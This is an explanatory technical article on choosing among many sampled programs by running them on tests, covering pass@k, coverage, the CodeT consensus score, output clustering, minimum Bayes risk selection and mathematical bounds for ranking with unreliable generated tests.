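# Choosing among sampled programs by running them: how extra model calls buy more correct code

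## The problem of choosing one program from many samples

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description of what it should do, usually a few sentences of English and sometimes the opening line of a function. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text and code, now do much of this work, though not always reliably. A model may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, given the same request. Users can exploit this by asking for the same program many times, but they must then choose one from a mix of correct and incorrect programs.

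Execution-based reranking runs all the programs on tests or sample inputs and returns the one that the results favour. The tests may come from the user or from the model. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, CodeT, that samples both the programs and the tests from the same model.

### How one prompt yields many programs

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one according to a setting called the temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeating the request gives essentially the same program. This is called greedy decoding. At a positive temperature, the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, and raising the temperature evens them out, so less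 likely tokens come up more often. A single early token can decide whether a program sorts a list or loops over it, so a hundred samples can contain many different programs. A candidate is a program sampled for a task, and a model call is a request to a model.

The best temperature depends on how many candidates the user will draw. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, found that a 679-million-parameter version did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the average candidate worse but the candidates more varied, which helps when there are many and only one has to be correct. *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) tested higher temperatures on CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model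 from 2023. With 50 candidates per task, the chance of having a correct one peaked at temperatures between 1.6 and 1.8 on short functions, and between 1.2 and 1.4 on harder contest problems.

### How tests decide what is correct

Researchers check whether a candidate program works by running it rather than comparing its text with a reference solution, because programs with very different text can behave identically. A test consists of an input and the output a correct program should give for it. A candidate passes if it finishes without an error and its output matches. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare methods, count a candidate as correct if it passes every test in a grading set.

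"Correct" in this sense is weaker than the everyday word. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements, but its last line converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. The benchmark's original tests happened not to expose the error. A wrong candidate that gets past a verifier, meaning anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates, is called a false positive.

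Who can see a test matters as much as what it checks.

- A public test comes with the task, like the worked examples in a contest problem, and a system may use it to choose among candidates.
- A hidden test serves only to grade the final answer.
- A generated test is an input with an expected output, both written by a model. Either may be wrong: the input may break the rules of the task, or the output may be a mistake.

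If hidden tests leak into the selection step, the results mean little. *PaT* (2026) points out that the original prompts of MBPP, a widely used benchmark, contain the tests that grade the answer, and this favours any method that selects or refines candidates. As a precaution, Chen, Zhang and colleagues deleted all example inputs and outputs from the task descriptions before sampling programs.

Running the candidates is also risky because nobody has read them first. They are often faulty, and models learn from public code that includes malicious programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues therefore ran theirs in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program from altering the host machine, remaining on it, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. They used gVisor, which emulates the host's resources so that the program never touches the real ones, and firewall rules that blocked all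 network traffic except what the experiment needed.

### Pass@k, coverage and selected accuracy

The usual measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k randomly drawn candidates is correct. Drawing k candidates once per task gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues, in the Codex paper, instead sampled a larger number N for each task (200 in their experiments), counted the c correct ones, and computed

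pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a draw of k candidates misses every correct one. Averaging the result over all tasks gives the score for the benchmark.

Suppose a model produces 10 candidates, 2 of them correct, and we want to estimate pass@3, the chance that a draw of 3 contains at least one correct candidate. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible draws, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain no correct candidate, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. This estimate is unbiased. Plugging the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ instead gives 0.49, and for k above 1 this method gives estimates of pass@k that are too low on average.

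Researchers took up the selection problem because models solve many more tasks in many attempts than in one. In Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments on CodeT, an early OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, had a pass@1 of 33.5% and a pass@100 of 77.4% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short tasks. It therefore solved roughly 55 tasks with one attempt and 127 when any of 100 attempts could count. For some 72 tasks, then, the hundred candidates typically included a correct program, but a user who picked one at random would usually have missed it.

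Pass@100 assumes that a correct candidate will be recognised whenever the pool contains one, so coverage and selected accuracy need to be measured separately. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one sampled candidate is correct. Selected accuracy is the share for which the one candidate finally returned is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between producing correct samples and identifying them, and notes that coverage is an upper bound on what any selection method can achieve. Contests allow a measure between the two. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) evaluates AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest-programming system, using n@k, where the system samples k candidates and may submit n of them for grading. With n = 1 this is selected accuracy, and with n = k it is pass@k.

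In their CodeLlama experiments, Li and colleagues reported both quantities for the same pools of 50 candidates. HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench are benchmarks, described below.

| Program returned | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random candidate | 30.2% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
| The greedy program (temperature zero) | 39.0% | 44.8% | 13.4% |
| A candidate that passes the public tests | 59.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% |
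| A correct candidate whenever one exists (coverage) | 76.2% | 72.0% | 44.1% |

On HumanEval+, a random candidate from the varied, high-temperature pool scores almost nine points lower than the single greedy program, so sampling many candidates without a way to choose among them would have lowered accuracy. Choosing with even a handful of public tests raises accuracy well above the greedy program's, but still misses a further 11 to 17 points of possible improvement.

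Selecting a program without running any code recovers less. Chen, Tworek and colleagues chose the candidate whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. For Codex-S, a version with extra training on standalone functions, this raised accuracy on HumanEval from 37.7% with one sample to 44.5% with a hundred. Coverage was 77.5%, so the method closed about a sixth of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage.

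### The pass matrix

Running every candidate on every test produces a table of passes and failures. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this pass matrix. With n candidates and m tests, the entry in row i and column j is 1 if candidate i passes test j and 0 if it does not. In a small invented example, the task is to return the square of a number, and a model has written three candidates and four tests, the last of which is wrong.

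| Candidate | f(0) = 0 | f(2) = 4 | f(3) = 9 | f(3) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x * x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x ** 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x + x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every candidate passes three tests, so counting passes leaves a three-way tie between two correct programs and a wrong one. The first two tests are valid but don't help with the choice, since doubling and squaring give the same results for 0 and 2. The fourth test contains the same mistake as the third candidate, so that candidate passes it. A person who knows what squaring is can see this at once, but a reranking system has only the pass/fail results. Sun and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular, because the system must know which programs are right to find the good tests, and it needs good tests to find the right programs.

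Real matrices are much larger. Sun and colleagues used about 200 candidates and 500 tests per task, or roughly 100,000 entries for one short function.

### What a model call costs

Filling in the matrix takes ordinary computing time, but generating the candidates and tests takes model calls, which providers charge for by the token. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much. At the Opus price, a call with a 1,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer costs 5.5 cents. Generating a hundred candidates this way costs $5.50, and generating the tests costs extra.

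The number of calls is a convenient but rough measure of cost. A call that returns one test may use a few dozen tokens, while a model that reasons at length before answering may use many thousands. On repository tasks, one attempt takes many calls, as the model opens files, makes edits and reads the results. In 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues paid between $0.0072 and $0.17 per such attempt, depending on the model. Extra calls can also add waiting time, which is why *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a study of models that review each other's code, reports cost and latency alongside the pass rate.

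A fair comparison must also account for how much computation each method uses. A method that makes sixteen model calls will often beat a single attempt merely because it had more tries. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on the quality of generated code, Kadam (2026) found that few studies compared methods using equal amounts of computation, and argues that researchers should report gains over plain repeated sampling that uses the same amount.

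### The benchmarks and their condition in 2026

Most research on reranking uses a handful of benchmarks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for the Codex paper. Its tasks are to write short Python functions, with about eight tests each. MBPP, from Google, has 974 short Python tasks with three tests each. Both have stricter "+" versions. HumanEval+, by Liu and colleagues, averages 764 tests per task, and the added tests lowered the pass@k of the models tested by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. MBPP+ covers 378 of the MBPP tasks, with clearer descriptions. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MBPP+ adds about 104 tests per task.

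APPS contains 10,000 problems from coding websites at three levels of difficulty. CodeContests, which DeepMind built for AlphaCode, collects competition problems and adds hidden tests. According to the AlphaCode paper, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all tests in older contest datasets were wrong, and the added tests cut that share to 4%. LiveCodeBench gathers problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can restrict a comparison to problems newer than a model's training data.

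SWE-bench is built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change that passes two sets of hidden tests. The tests in one set failed before the fix, and those in the other check that nothing else broke. Variants include Lite, a subset with simpler edits, and Verified, 500 tasks that engineers screened for fairness. SWE-bench Pro is a later, harder benchmark with the same design.

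Several of these benchmarks no longer separate strong models. Michels and colleagues put frontier models at or above 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97.00% by September 2026, and Kadam treats that benchmark, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the latest LiveCodeBench release as useful only for comparison with earlier work. That LiveCodeBench release ends in April 2025, so it has no unseen problems for newer models, and *BenchEvolver* (2026) classed 57 of 80 hard problems from it as saturated for frontier systems. If a model solves 97% of tasks on its first attempt, reranking can add at most three percentage points, so most of the large gains in the literature come from older and weaker models.

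Some of the remaining failures on SWE-bench are caused by faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function that the bug report never names, so a valid fix fails unless it happens to define a function with that name. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fixes or problem details for some tasks, a sign that these had been in their training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Scores on the public Pro tasks had by then risen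 from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study selection in several ways, which answer different questions. Mathematical analysis can show how the accuracy of the selected programs depends on the error rates of candidates and tests, but only under assumptions that real models may violate, such as that errors in the two are independent. Experiments that apply several ranking methods to the same candidates isolate the effect of the ranking rule. Audits of generated tests measure how often the expected outputs are wrong and how many faulty programs pass. Curves of accuracy against the number of model calls show where further calls stop helping, and experiments that add better prompts or repair can show whether the same calls would help more elsewhere. Programming contests provide fresh problems and thorough hidden tests, though the tasks are self-contained and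 precisely specified. Bug fixes in real repositories are closer to a programmer's daily work, but their hidden tests are less trustworthy.

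## How CodeT and related methods rank programs by running them

A pass matrix shows which candidates passed which tests, but choosing a candidate from it requires a ranking rule. CodeT combines the number of tests a candidate passes with the number of other candidates that pass exactly the same tests. Most alternatives use only one of these counts, or ignore expected outputs and compare the candidates with each other.

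### Getting programs and tests from one model

For each task, CodeT makes one batch of model calls for candidates and another for tests. The prompt for tests stops at the point where a test would begin. For a function called `square`, it would look roughly like this:

```
def square(x):
    """Return the square of x."""
    pass

# check the correctness of square
assert
```

`pass` is Python's placeholder for an empty function body, so the model has no body left to write. The comment indicates what should come next, and the bare `assert` sets the format. The model continues with something like `square(3) == 9`, which supplies an input and its expected output.

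Chen and colleagues sampled from this prompt 100 times per task on HumanEval and MBPP and kept the first five valid assertions from each sample, so a task could have up to 500 tests. Their strongest model, code-davinci-002, produced an average of 391 tests per HumanEval task. Generating the candidate programs took another 100 model calls, for a total of 200 per task.

Deleting the worked examples from the task descriptions affected the ranking much more than the programs. When Chen and colleagues left the examples in, the greedy accuracy of code-davinci-002 on HumanEval barely rose, from 47.0% to 47.6%, but its accuracy with CodeT rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. The examples include real grading tests, which the model can copy into the tests it writes, but outside a benchmark there is no reason to delete them.

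### From pass patterns to a choice

Once the model has written the candidates and tests, the rest is ordinary computing:

1. Run every candidate on every test, with a time limit for each run (a tenth of a second in the original experiments).
2. Group the candidates that pass exactly the same tests. Each group, together with the tests its members pass, is a consensus set S.
3. Score each consensus set by f(S) = |Sx| · |Sy|, where |Sx| is the number of candidates in it and |Sy| the number of tests.
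4. Return any candidate from the set with the highest score.

The last step can be arbitrary because programs in the same group pass exactly the same tests. A user who can try several programs takes one from each of the best-scoring groups.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the score with three candidates and five tests for a function that squares a number. Two candidates pass the same three tests, so their set scores 2 × 3 = 6. The third passes four tests and would win if programs were ranked only by tests passed, but no other candidate passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. The score also breaks the tie in the earlier squaring example, where all three candidates passed three tests, because the two correct programs score 6 and the doubling program scores 3.

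Real pools split into more groups. On HumanEval, 100 candidates from code-cushman-001 formed about 27 groups per task on average, and the winning group had about ten members. Copies of the same program count separately, so a program the model writes five times adds five members to its group. Removing duplicates made little consistent difference. With the same model and benchmark, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 46.9% when Chen and colleagues removed duplicate programs, and fell to 42.2% when they removed duplicate tests instead.

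### The idea behind CodeT: RANSAC

The term "consensus set" comes from random sample consensus (RANSAC), a method for fitting a model to data that contains gross errors. Fischler and Bolles (1981) introduced it for image analysis in *Random Sample Consensus*. One use was to locate a camera from the landmarks in its picture, even though landmark-detection software sometimes makes large mistakes.

For example, when fitting a straight line, ordinary least squares uses every point, so a few outliers can pull the line away from the rest. RANSAC instead picks two points at random, draws the line through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. After many repetitions, it keeps the line with the most points nearby. This works because a line through two good points passes near the other good points, while a line through an outlier usually passes near few others.

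In CodeT, each random draw is a candidate and a test. If the candidate passes the test, the pair is a guess about what the function should do, just as two points are a guess about the line. The set S that supports this guess contains all the candidates that pass exactly the same tests as the drawn candidate, along with those tests, and f(S) is the number of candidate-test pairs in S. Chen and colleagues first present the algorithm as repeated random draws, but with a few hundred programs and tests, a computer can list every such set without random sampling.

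Their argument for the score relies on two assumptions:

- The model samples programs and tests independently and at random.
- Wrong programs are diverse, so two of them are unlikely to pass the same set of tests by chance.

CodeT's prompt for tests contains a placeholder instead of a candidate program, which helps keep the tests independent of the programs. Assertions from the same completion are less independent of each other, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

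Independent draws can still contain the same mistake. Suppose a phrase in a task leads a model to the wrong interpretation 60% of the time. Most programs and most tests will then be wrong in the same way, even if the model produced each in a separate call. RANSAC would also fail if the bad points formed their own line. Random measurement errors seldom do that, but a model's errors about a task can easily follow a pattern.

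### Why CodeT counts both programs and tests

One HumanEval task asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. For this task, code-cushman-001 produced a group of 61 correct candidates that passed 218 generated tests, and a group of 30 wrong candidates that passed 226. The wrong candidates also accept numbers equal to the threshold. Ranking the groups by tests passed would select the wrong one, but CodeT multiplies the number of candidates by the number of tests passed, so the correct group wins with a score of 61 × 218 = 13,298 against 30 × 226 = 6,780.

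The correct and wrong programs behave differently only when the largest number in the list equals the threshold. The wrong programs passed more tests, so for those inputs the model must have written eight more tests with the wrong expected output than with the right one. The correct programs still ranked higher because more of them agreed with one another.

Group size can also be misleading. In an invented example, the task is to count the vowels in a word, in upper or lower case. A model writes nine candidates and four tests, and the expected outputs are all correct: 2 for "tree", 3 for "idea", 2 for "Anna" and 2 for "true".

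| What the candidates do | Candidates | "tree" | "idea" | "Anna" | "true" | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all vowels (correct) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Count lower-case vowels only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forget the letter u | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return the vowels themselves | 3 | ee | iea | Aa | ue | 0 |

The largest group returns letters, but the task requires a number. A rule based only on group size would choose this group, but under CodeT it scores 3 × 0 = 0. The correct pair scores 2 × 4 = 8, and the other two pairs score 6 each.

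The published formula gives equal weight to the number of candidates and the number of tests they pass. In their experiments, however, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of candidates, √|Sx| · |Sy|, because they considered passing more tests to be stronger evidence than having more programs that behave alike. Under the plain product, one candidate that passes five tests ties with five candidates that pass the same one test. With the square root, the lone candidate scores 5 and the group of five scores about 2.2.

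This choice can determine whether the selected program is correct. For a function that removes vowels from a text, code-cushman-001 produced 41 wrong candidates that left upper-case vowels in place and passed 147 tests. Another 31 candidates were correct and passed 170. Multiplying the number of candidates by the number of tests passed ranks the wrong group first, with a score of 6,027 to 5,270. Using the square root of the number of candidates instead ranks the correct group first, by about 947 to 941. Chen and colleagues found that the square root did as well as or better than the plain product across their models and benchmarks.

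Even so, the square root sometimes gives group size too much weight. In a task to check whether a string's length is prime, 20 candidates wrongly treated 1 as prime and passed 205 tests, while nine correct candidates passed 222. The wrong group scored higher, about 917 to 666, although ranking by tests passed alone would have put the correct group ahead.

To see what each count contributes, Chen and colleagues ranked the same consensus sets by the number of programs alone and by the number of tests alone. The table shows selected accuracy on HumanEval for three OpenAI models from the early Codex period.

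| Ranking | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy program) | 33.5% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Tests only | 29.9% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Programs only | 41.2% | 44.4% | 55.9% |
| Both (CodeT) | 44.5% | 50.2% | 65.8% |

For the two weaker models, choosing by tests alone was worse than taking the greedy program. Under that rule, a single odd candidate can win by matching many wrong tests. With code-davinci-002, which wrote more accurate tests, tests became the more useful of the two counts. Using both counts was best for every model, beating the better single count by 3.3 to 7.4 percentage points. The smallest gain is about five of the 164 tasks, which is weak evidence alone, but the gain grew with each stronger model.

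### When the model misreads the task

Using two counts helps only if the errors in programs and tests are at least partly different. Suppose a task asks for the number of days from one date to another, including both the first and last day, and gives no worked example. Seven of ten candidates subtract the dates without adding one, and 14 of the 20 generated tests contain the same mistake. The other three candidates and six tests are correct.

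The wrong group has more programs (7 against 3) and passes more tests (14 against 6), so CodeT chooses it by 98 to 18. The square root doesn't change the choice, and neither does ignoring the expected outputs, since the seven wrong programs still agree with one another. Any rule that relies only on the model's own programs and tests will fail here. A single example from the user, such as 3 days for 1 May to 3 May, would eliminate all seven.

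Chen and colleagues found a case of this kind in a task that asks for the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Sixteen wrong candidates passed 102 tests, while seven correct ones passed 96. The wrong program discards its running total whenever that total is negative. That is a standard step in finding the *largest* sum, but here it makes the program return −2 for the list −1, −2 instead of −3.

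With code-cushman-001, CodeT failed this way on 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, ranking another group first even though the model had produced a correct candidate. Chen and colleagues checked these cases by hand and attributed 20% to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. The assumption that wrong programs seldom agree therefore fails for a substantial share of tasks, at least with a model this weak.

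### Filtering and counting passes

The simplest alternative to CodeT is to discard every candidate that fails a public test. This requires expected outputs, but they come with the task and are usually right, so filtering can catch a misreading of the task even when the model's own tests contain the same mistake.

Filtering programs on public tests is limited because problems have few of them. The contest problems that Li and colleagues used for AlphaCode had about two example tests each. Filtering on these removed roughly 99% of the samples, but with a million samples per problem, thousands of candidates could remain. The filter doesn't rank these candidates, so a system needs a second rule to choose among them. It also needs a fallback, because on about 10% of problems no sample passed the example tests.

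Filtering is too strict for generated tests. In the threshold task, some expected outputs were wrong, so no correct program could have passed every test. Counting passes is less strict. It scores each candidate by the share of tests it passes, so a wrong test lowers a correct program's score but doesn't eliminate it. But every test has the same weight, so a wrong test for an important corner case counts as much as a correct one.

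Counting passes also leaves many ties, since correct programs usually get the same score. These ties matter only when a wrong program ties with a correct one. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) describes CoSPlay, a system that breaks ties by checking which outputs the most candidates agree on. CodeT instead includes agreement in the score itself, so a large group of agreeing programs can outrank a smaller group that passes more tests.

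### Clustering by outputs

The expected output is usually the hardest part of a test to write. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* that producing a complete test for a contest problem is often as difficult as solving the problem. Several ranking rules avoid this difficulty by using only inputs. They run all the candidates on the same inputs and compare the outputs with each other.

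For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to write test inputs from problem descriptions. After filtering, they ran the remaining candidates on these inputs and put those with identical outputs into the same cluster. AlphaCode could submit ten programs per problem. It submitted one from each cluster, starting with the largest, to avoid using several submissions on programs that differ in their text but do the same thing. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went through them again, choosing programs it had not yet submitted.

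Li and colleagues found that going through the clusters from largest to smallest worked best. They suggest that programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike and form larger clusters. CodeT makes essentially the same assumption about wrong programs.

The inputs do not have to be valid. If a task promises a positive number and the input is −5, no output is right or wrong, but a difference in how two programs react still shows that they work differently. However, because the task doesn't specify how to handle such an input, it can also separate two correct programs and make the correct cluster smaller.

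Some wrong programs also agree for trivial reasons. Chen and colleagues built their own version of AlphaCode's clustering, using the inputs from CodeT's tests. On HumanEval, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points lower than ranking consensus sets by number of programs. They attribute the gap to programs that return nothing, zero or an empty string whatever the input. Because their outputs are identical, these programs form a large cluster, but they rarely pass a test with an expected output. On CodeContests, about 92 of every 1,000 candidates from code-davinci-002 simply returned their input or a constant. CodeT already ranked most of these low, and removing them beforehand raised its accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.7%.

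### Minimum Bayes risk selection

Comparing outputs also has a basis in statistics. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, define minimum Bayes risk decoding as choosing the output with the lowest expected error rather than the highest probability. These can be different programs, because there are many ways to write the same function. For example, a model might give one wrong program a probability of 10% and each of 30 correct variants a probability of 1%. The wrong program is then the most probable single text, even though the correct behaviour has a total probability of 30%.

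Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, applied this idea to programs in a method called MBR-exec. It treats every other candidate as a possible right answer, and measures how far a candidate p differs from all of them:

risk(p) = Σ ℓ(p, q), summed over all candidates q

The method returns the candidate with the lowest risk. The formula doesn't need to include probabilities, because the model already produces its more probable programs more often, and each copy adds to the sum. The loss ℓ, which measures the difference between two programs, comes in two forms:

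- The hard loss is 1 if the outputs differ on any input, and 0 if they match on all of them.
- The soft loss is the share of inputs on which the outputs differ.

Shi and colleagues treat a program that crashes as different from every other program, including others that crash, so that MBR-exec can't pick a crashing program just because many others crash too. If several candidates have the same risk, it returns the one with the highest probability under the model.

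With the hard loss, the method is almost the same as choosing the largest output cluster. If a candidate belongs to a cluster of g programs out of n, its outputs differ from those of the other n − g programs, so its risk is n − g. The largest cluster therefore has the lowest risk. The soft loss instead gives partial credit to programs that agree on most inputs.

In the vowel example, the three candidates that return letters have the lowest hard risk, 9 − 3 = 6, compared with 7 for the other six. But their outputs never match those of the others, so their soft risk is also 6. The correct programs disagree with these three on every input and with each of the four remaining candidates on one input in four, so their soft risk is 3 + 4 × ¼ = 4. The programs with a single mistake have a soft risk of 4.5, because those with different mistakes also disagree with each other on two inputs. The soft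 loss therefore selects a correct program even though the correct group is not the largest. This works because the programs with a single mistake don't all make the same one, and they agree with the correct programs on the other inputs.

Shi and colleagues tested MBR-exec with 25 candidates per task from code-davinci-001. On Spider, a benchmark of questions that a model must translate into database queries, a single sampled query was right 48.5% of the time and the greedy query 50.8%. MBR-exec raised this to 63.6%, but a good part of the gain may have come from avoiding queries that crash. When they discarded the crashing queries and chose the most probable of the rest, they got even better results on Spider than with MBR-exec.

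Most of these experiments used only one input per task, which makes the hard and soft losses identical. On MBPP, which had three inputs per task, using more than one improved accuracy, but Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two losses. Three inputs offer little room for partial agreement. Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison of ranking rules used 100 or 200 generated tests per task and found clear differences.

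Ma and colleagues use another form of partial agreement. For each input, they find the most common output and give one vote to every candidate that produced it. The candidate with the most votes wins. In the vowel example, the correct programs give the most common output on all four inputs and get four votes. The programs with one mistake get three, and those that return letters get none. A different set of candidates can make the correct output the most common one on each input, so no two programs have to agree on every input.

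### What each rule needs

The table applies the rules to the nine vowel-counting candidates. The filter assumes the task came with one public test, which checks that the output for "tree" is 2. CodeT uses the plain product. Lower is better for the two risks.

| Rule | Needs | Correct (2) | Lower case only (2) | Forget u (2) | Return letters (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by public test | Inputs and expected outputs from the user | keep | keep | keep | discard |
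| Count passes | Inputs and expected outputs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| CodeT score | Inputs and expected outputs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Size of output cluster | Inputs only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MBR-exec, hard risk | Inputs only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| MBR-exec, soft risk | Inputs only | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Votes per input | Inputs only | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the model had wrongly written 1 as the expected output for "Anna", the programs that count only lower-case vowels would pass all four tests, and the correct ones would pass three. Counting passes and CodeT would then both choose a wrong program. The soft risk and the votes would stay the same, because they don't use expected outputs.

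Some methods need neither inputs nor expected outputs. One ranks programs by log-probability. Another applies minimum Bayes risk to the text of the programs, choosing the candidate whose wording is most similar to the others. Shi and colleagues used the second method for Bash commands, which are difficult to run in a sandbox, and recommend it when the code can't be run. On MBPP and Spider, where they could run the programs, comparing outputs worked better.

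### How the rules are related

Several of these rules are versions of the same calculation. Li and colleagues show this for SRank, a method that To, Nguyen and Bui published in 2024. SRank groups candidates by their outputs, then scores each cluster by adding up the sizes of all clusters, each multiplied by the share of inputs on which it agrees with the cluster being scored. For the correct vowel counters, this gives 2 × 1 + 2 × ¾ + 2 × ¾ + 3 × 0 = 5. Since every candidate belongs to exactly one cluster, the sum is the candidate's total agreement with the whole pool. It equals the number of candidates, 9, minus the soft risk of 4, so SRank and the soft form of MBR-exec always choose the same cluster.

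Li and colleagues also present CodeT as a form of minimum Bayes risk selection, combined with a count of passed tests. This description holds in general, because if the loss is 0 for two candidates that pass the same tests and 1 otherwise, minimising risk means choosing the largest group of matching candidates. CodeT multiplies each group's size by the number of tests it passes. But their published formula counts two programs as agreeing only if both pass *every* generated test, whereas CodeT also groups programs that fail the same tests.

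Grouping programs by pass pattern can also give different groups from grouping them by output. Two programs with identical outputs always have the same pass pattern, but programs with different outputs can share one too. If the expected output is 2, a program that returns 0 and one that returns "ee" both fail, and CodeT treats the two failures alike, while output clustering separates them. This difference disappears for functions that return only true or false, since two programs that fail the same test without crashing must have returned the same wrong answer.

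None of these scores is the probability that a candidate is correct. Chen and colleagues chose the product and the square root because they seemed reasonable and worked in experiments, and another way of combining the counts might work better. Chen (2024), in *B4*, tries to derive the best rule from Bayesian statistics, given that both programs and tests may be wrong. B4 also scores each group of candidates that pass the same tests. But as Cai points out, the probability that a whole group is correct differs from the probability that one particular member is, and the user receives only one program.

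## Mathematical models of selection with unreliable tests

Several mathematical models calculate how often a ranking rule will select a correct program, given the error rates of the programs and tests. Each simplifies the problem differently. ACES scores every test separately, SPLIT treats all the checking as one verifier that accepts or rejects candidates, and B4 calculates which group of candidates is most probably correct. The results are exact under each model's assumptions, but those assumptions can fail when a language model misinterprets a task.

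### How much a single test helps

Sun and colleagues measure the value of a test by its discriminative power:

δ = α − β

Here α is the probability that a correct program passes the test, and β is the probability that a wrong one does. For each pair of one correct and one wrong candidate, the test scores +1 if only the correct one passes, −1 if only the wrong one passes, and 0 if both get the same result. The average score over all such pairs is δ.

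In the earlier squaring example, the tests f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 4 have a δ of 0 because both the squaring and doubling programs pass them. The correct test f(3) = 9 has a δ of 1, and the wrong test f(3) = 6 has a δ of −1. The four values add up to 0, so counting passes gave a tie.

A wrong test can still help. Suppose a task's input is always positive, and a model writes a test that expects an error message for −5. The test is wrong because the task doesn't require that error. But if half of the correct programs check their input and only a tenth of the wrong ones do, δ is 0.4, and the test improves the ranking.

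This is possible only if correct programs can behave differently. Chen's B4 assumes they can't, so every correct program passes all the right tests and fails all the wrong ones. In that case α is 0 for a wrong test, and δ is never positive. Cai examined 1,345 pass matrices from CoSPlay, of which 571 included a program that passed the held-out tests. In 156 of these, at least two such programs had different results on the generated tests. Each matrix had at most eight held-out tests, so some of those programs may be wrong, but the assumption looks doubtful for a sizable share of tasks.

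### How many tests a ranking needs

Suppose a pool contains at least one correct candidate and n⁻ wrong ones, and the average discriminative power of m tests, δ̄, is positive. Sun and colleagues prove that counting passes then achieves

Pass@k ≥ 1 − (n⁻/k) · exp(−m δ̄² / 2)

In this formula, Pass@k is the probability that a correct program is among the k highest-ranked candidates, rather than among k random ones. With k = 1, it is the probability that the selected program is correct.

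With 50 wrong candidates and δ̄ = 0.3, 100 tests guarantee a probability of about 0.44, and 200 tests guarantee about 0.99. With 50 tests the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. Because δ̄ is squared, halving the tests' discriminative power quadruples the number of tests needed. The number of wrong candidates matters less. At δ̄ = 0.3, about 15 extra tests make up for doubling it.

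The proof compares one correct candidate with one wrong one. The difference in their scores is a sum of m votes with an average of δ̄ each. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average, the wrong candidate ties or wins with probability at most exp(−m δ̄² / 2). Multiplying this by n⁻ gives an upper bound on the expected number of wrong candidates that tie or win. The top k can miss every correct candidate only if at least k wrong ones tie with or beat the best correct one. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected number divided by k.

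The guarantee can be far too cautious for real pools. Chen measured programs and tests from CodeGen, an early open model, on HumanEval. Roughly 30% of the tests were right, and wrong programs passed 40% of the right tests and 10% of the wrong ones. Under B4's assumptions, these figures give a δ of 0.6 for right tests and −0.1 for wrong tests, or 0.11 on average. With 50 wrong candidates, the formula would then need about 650 tests to guarantee anything.

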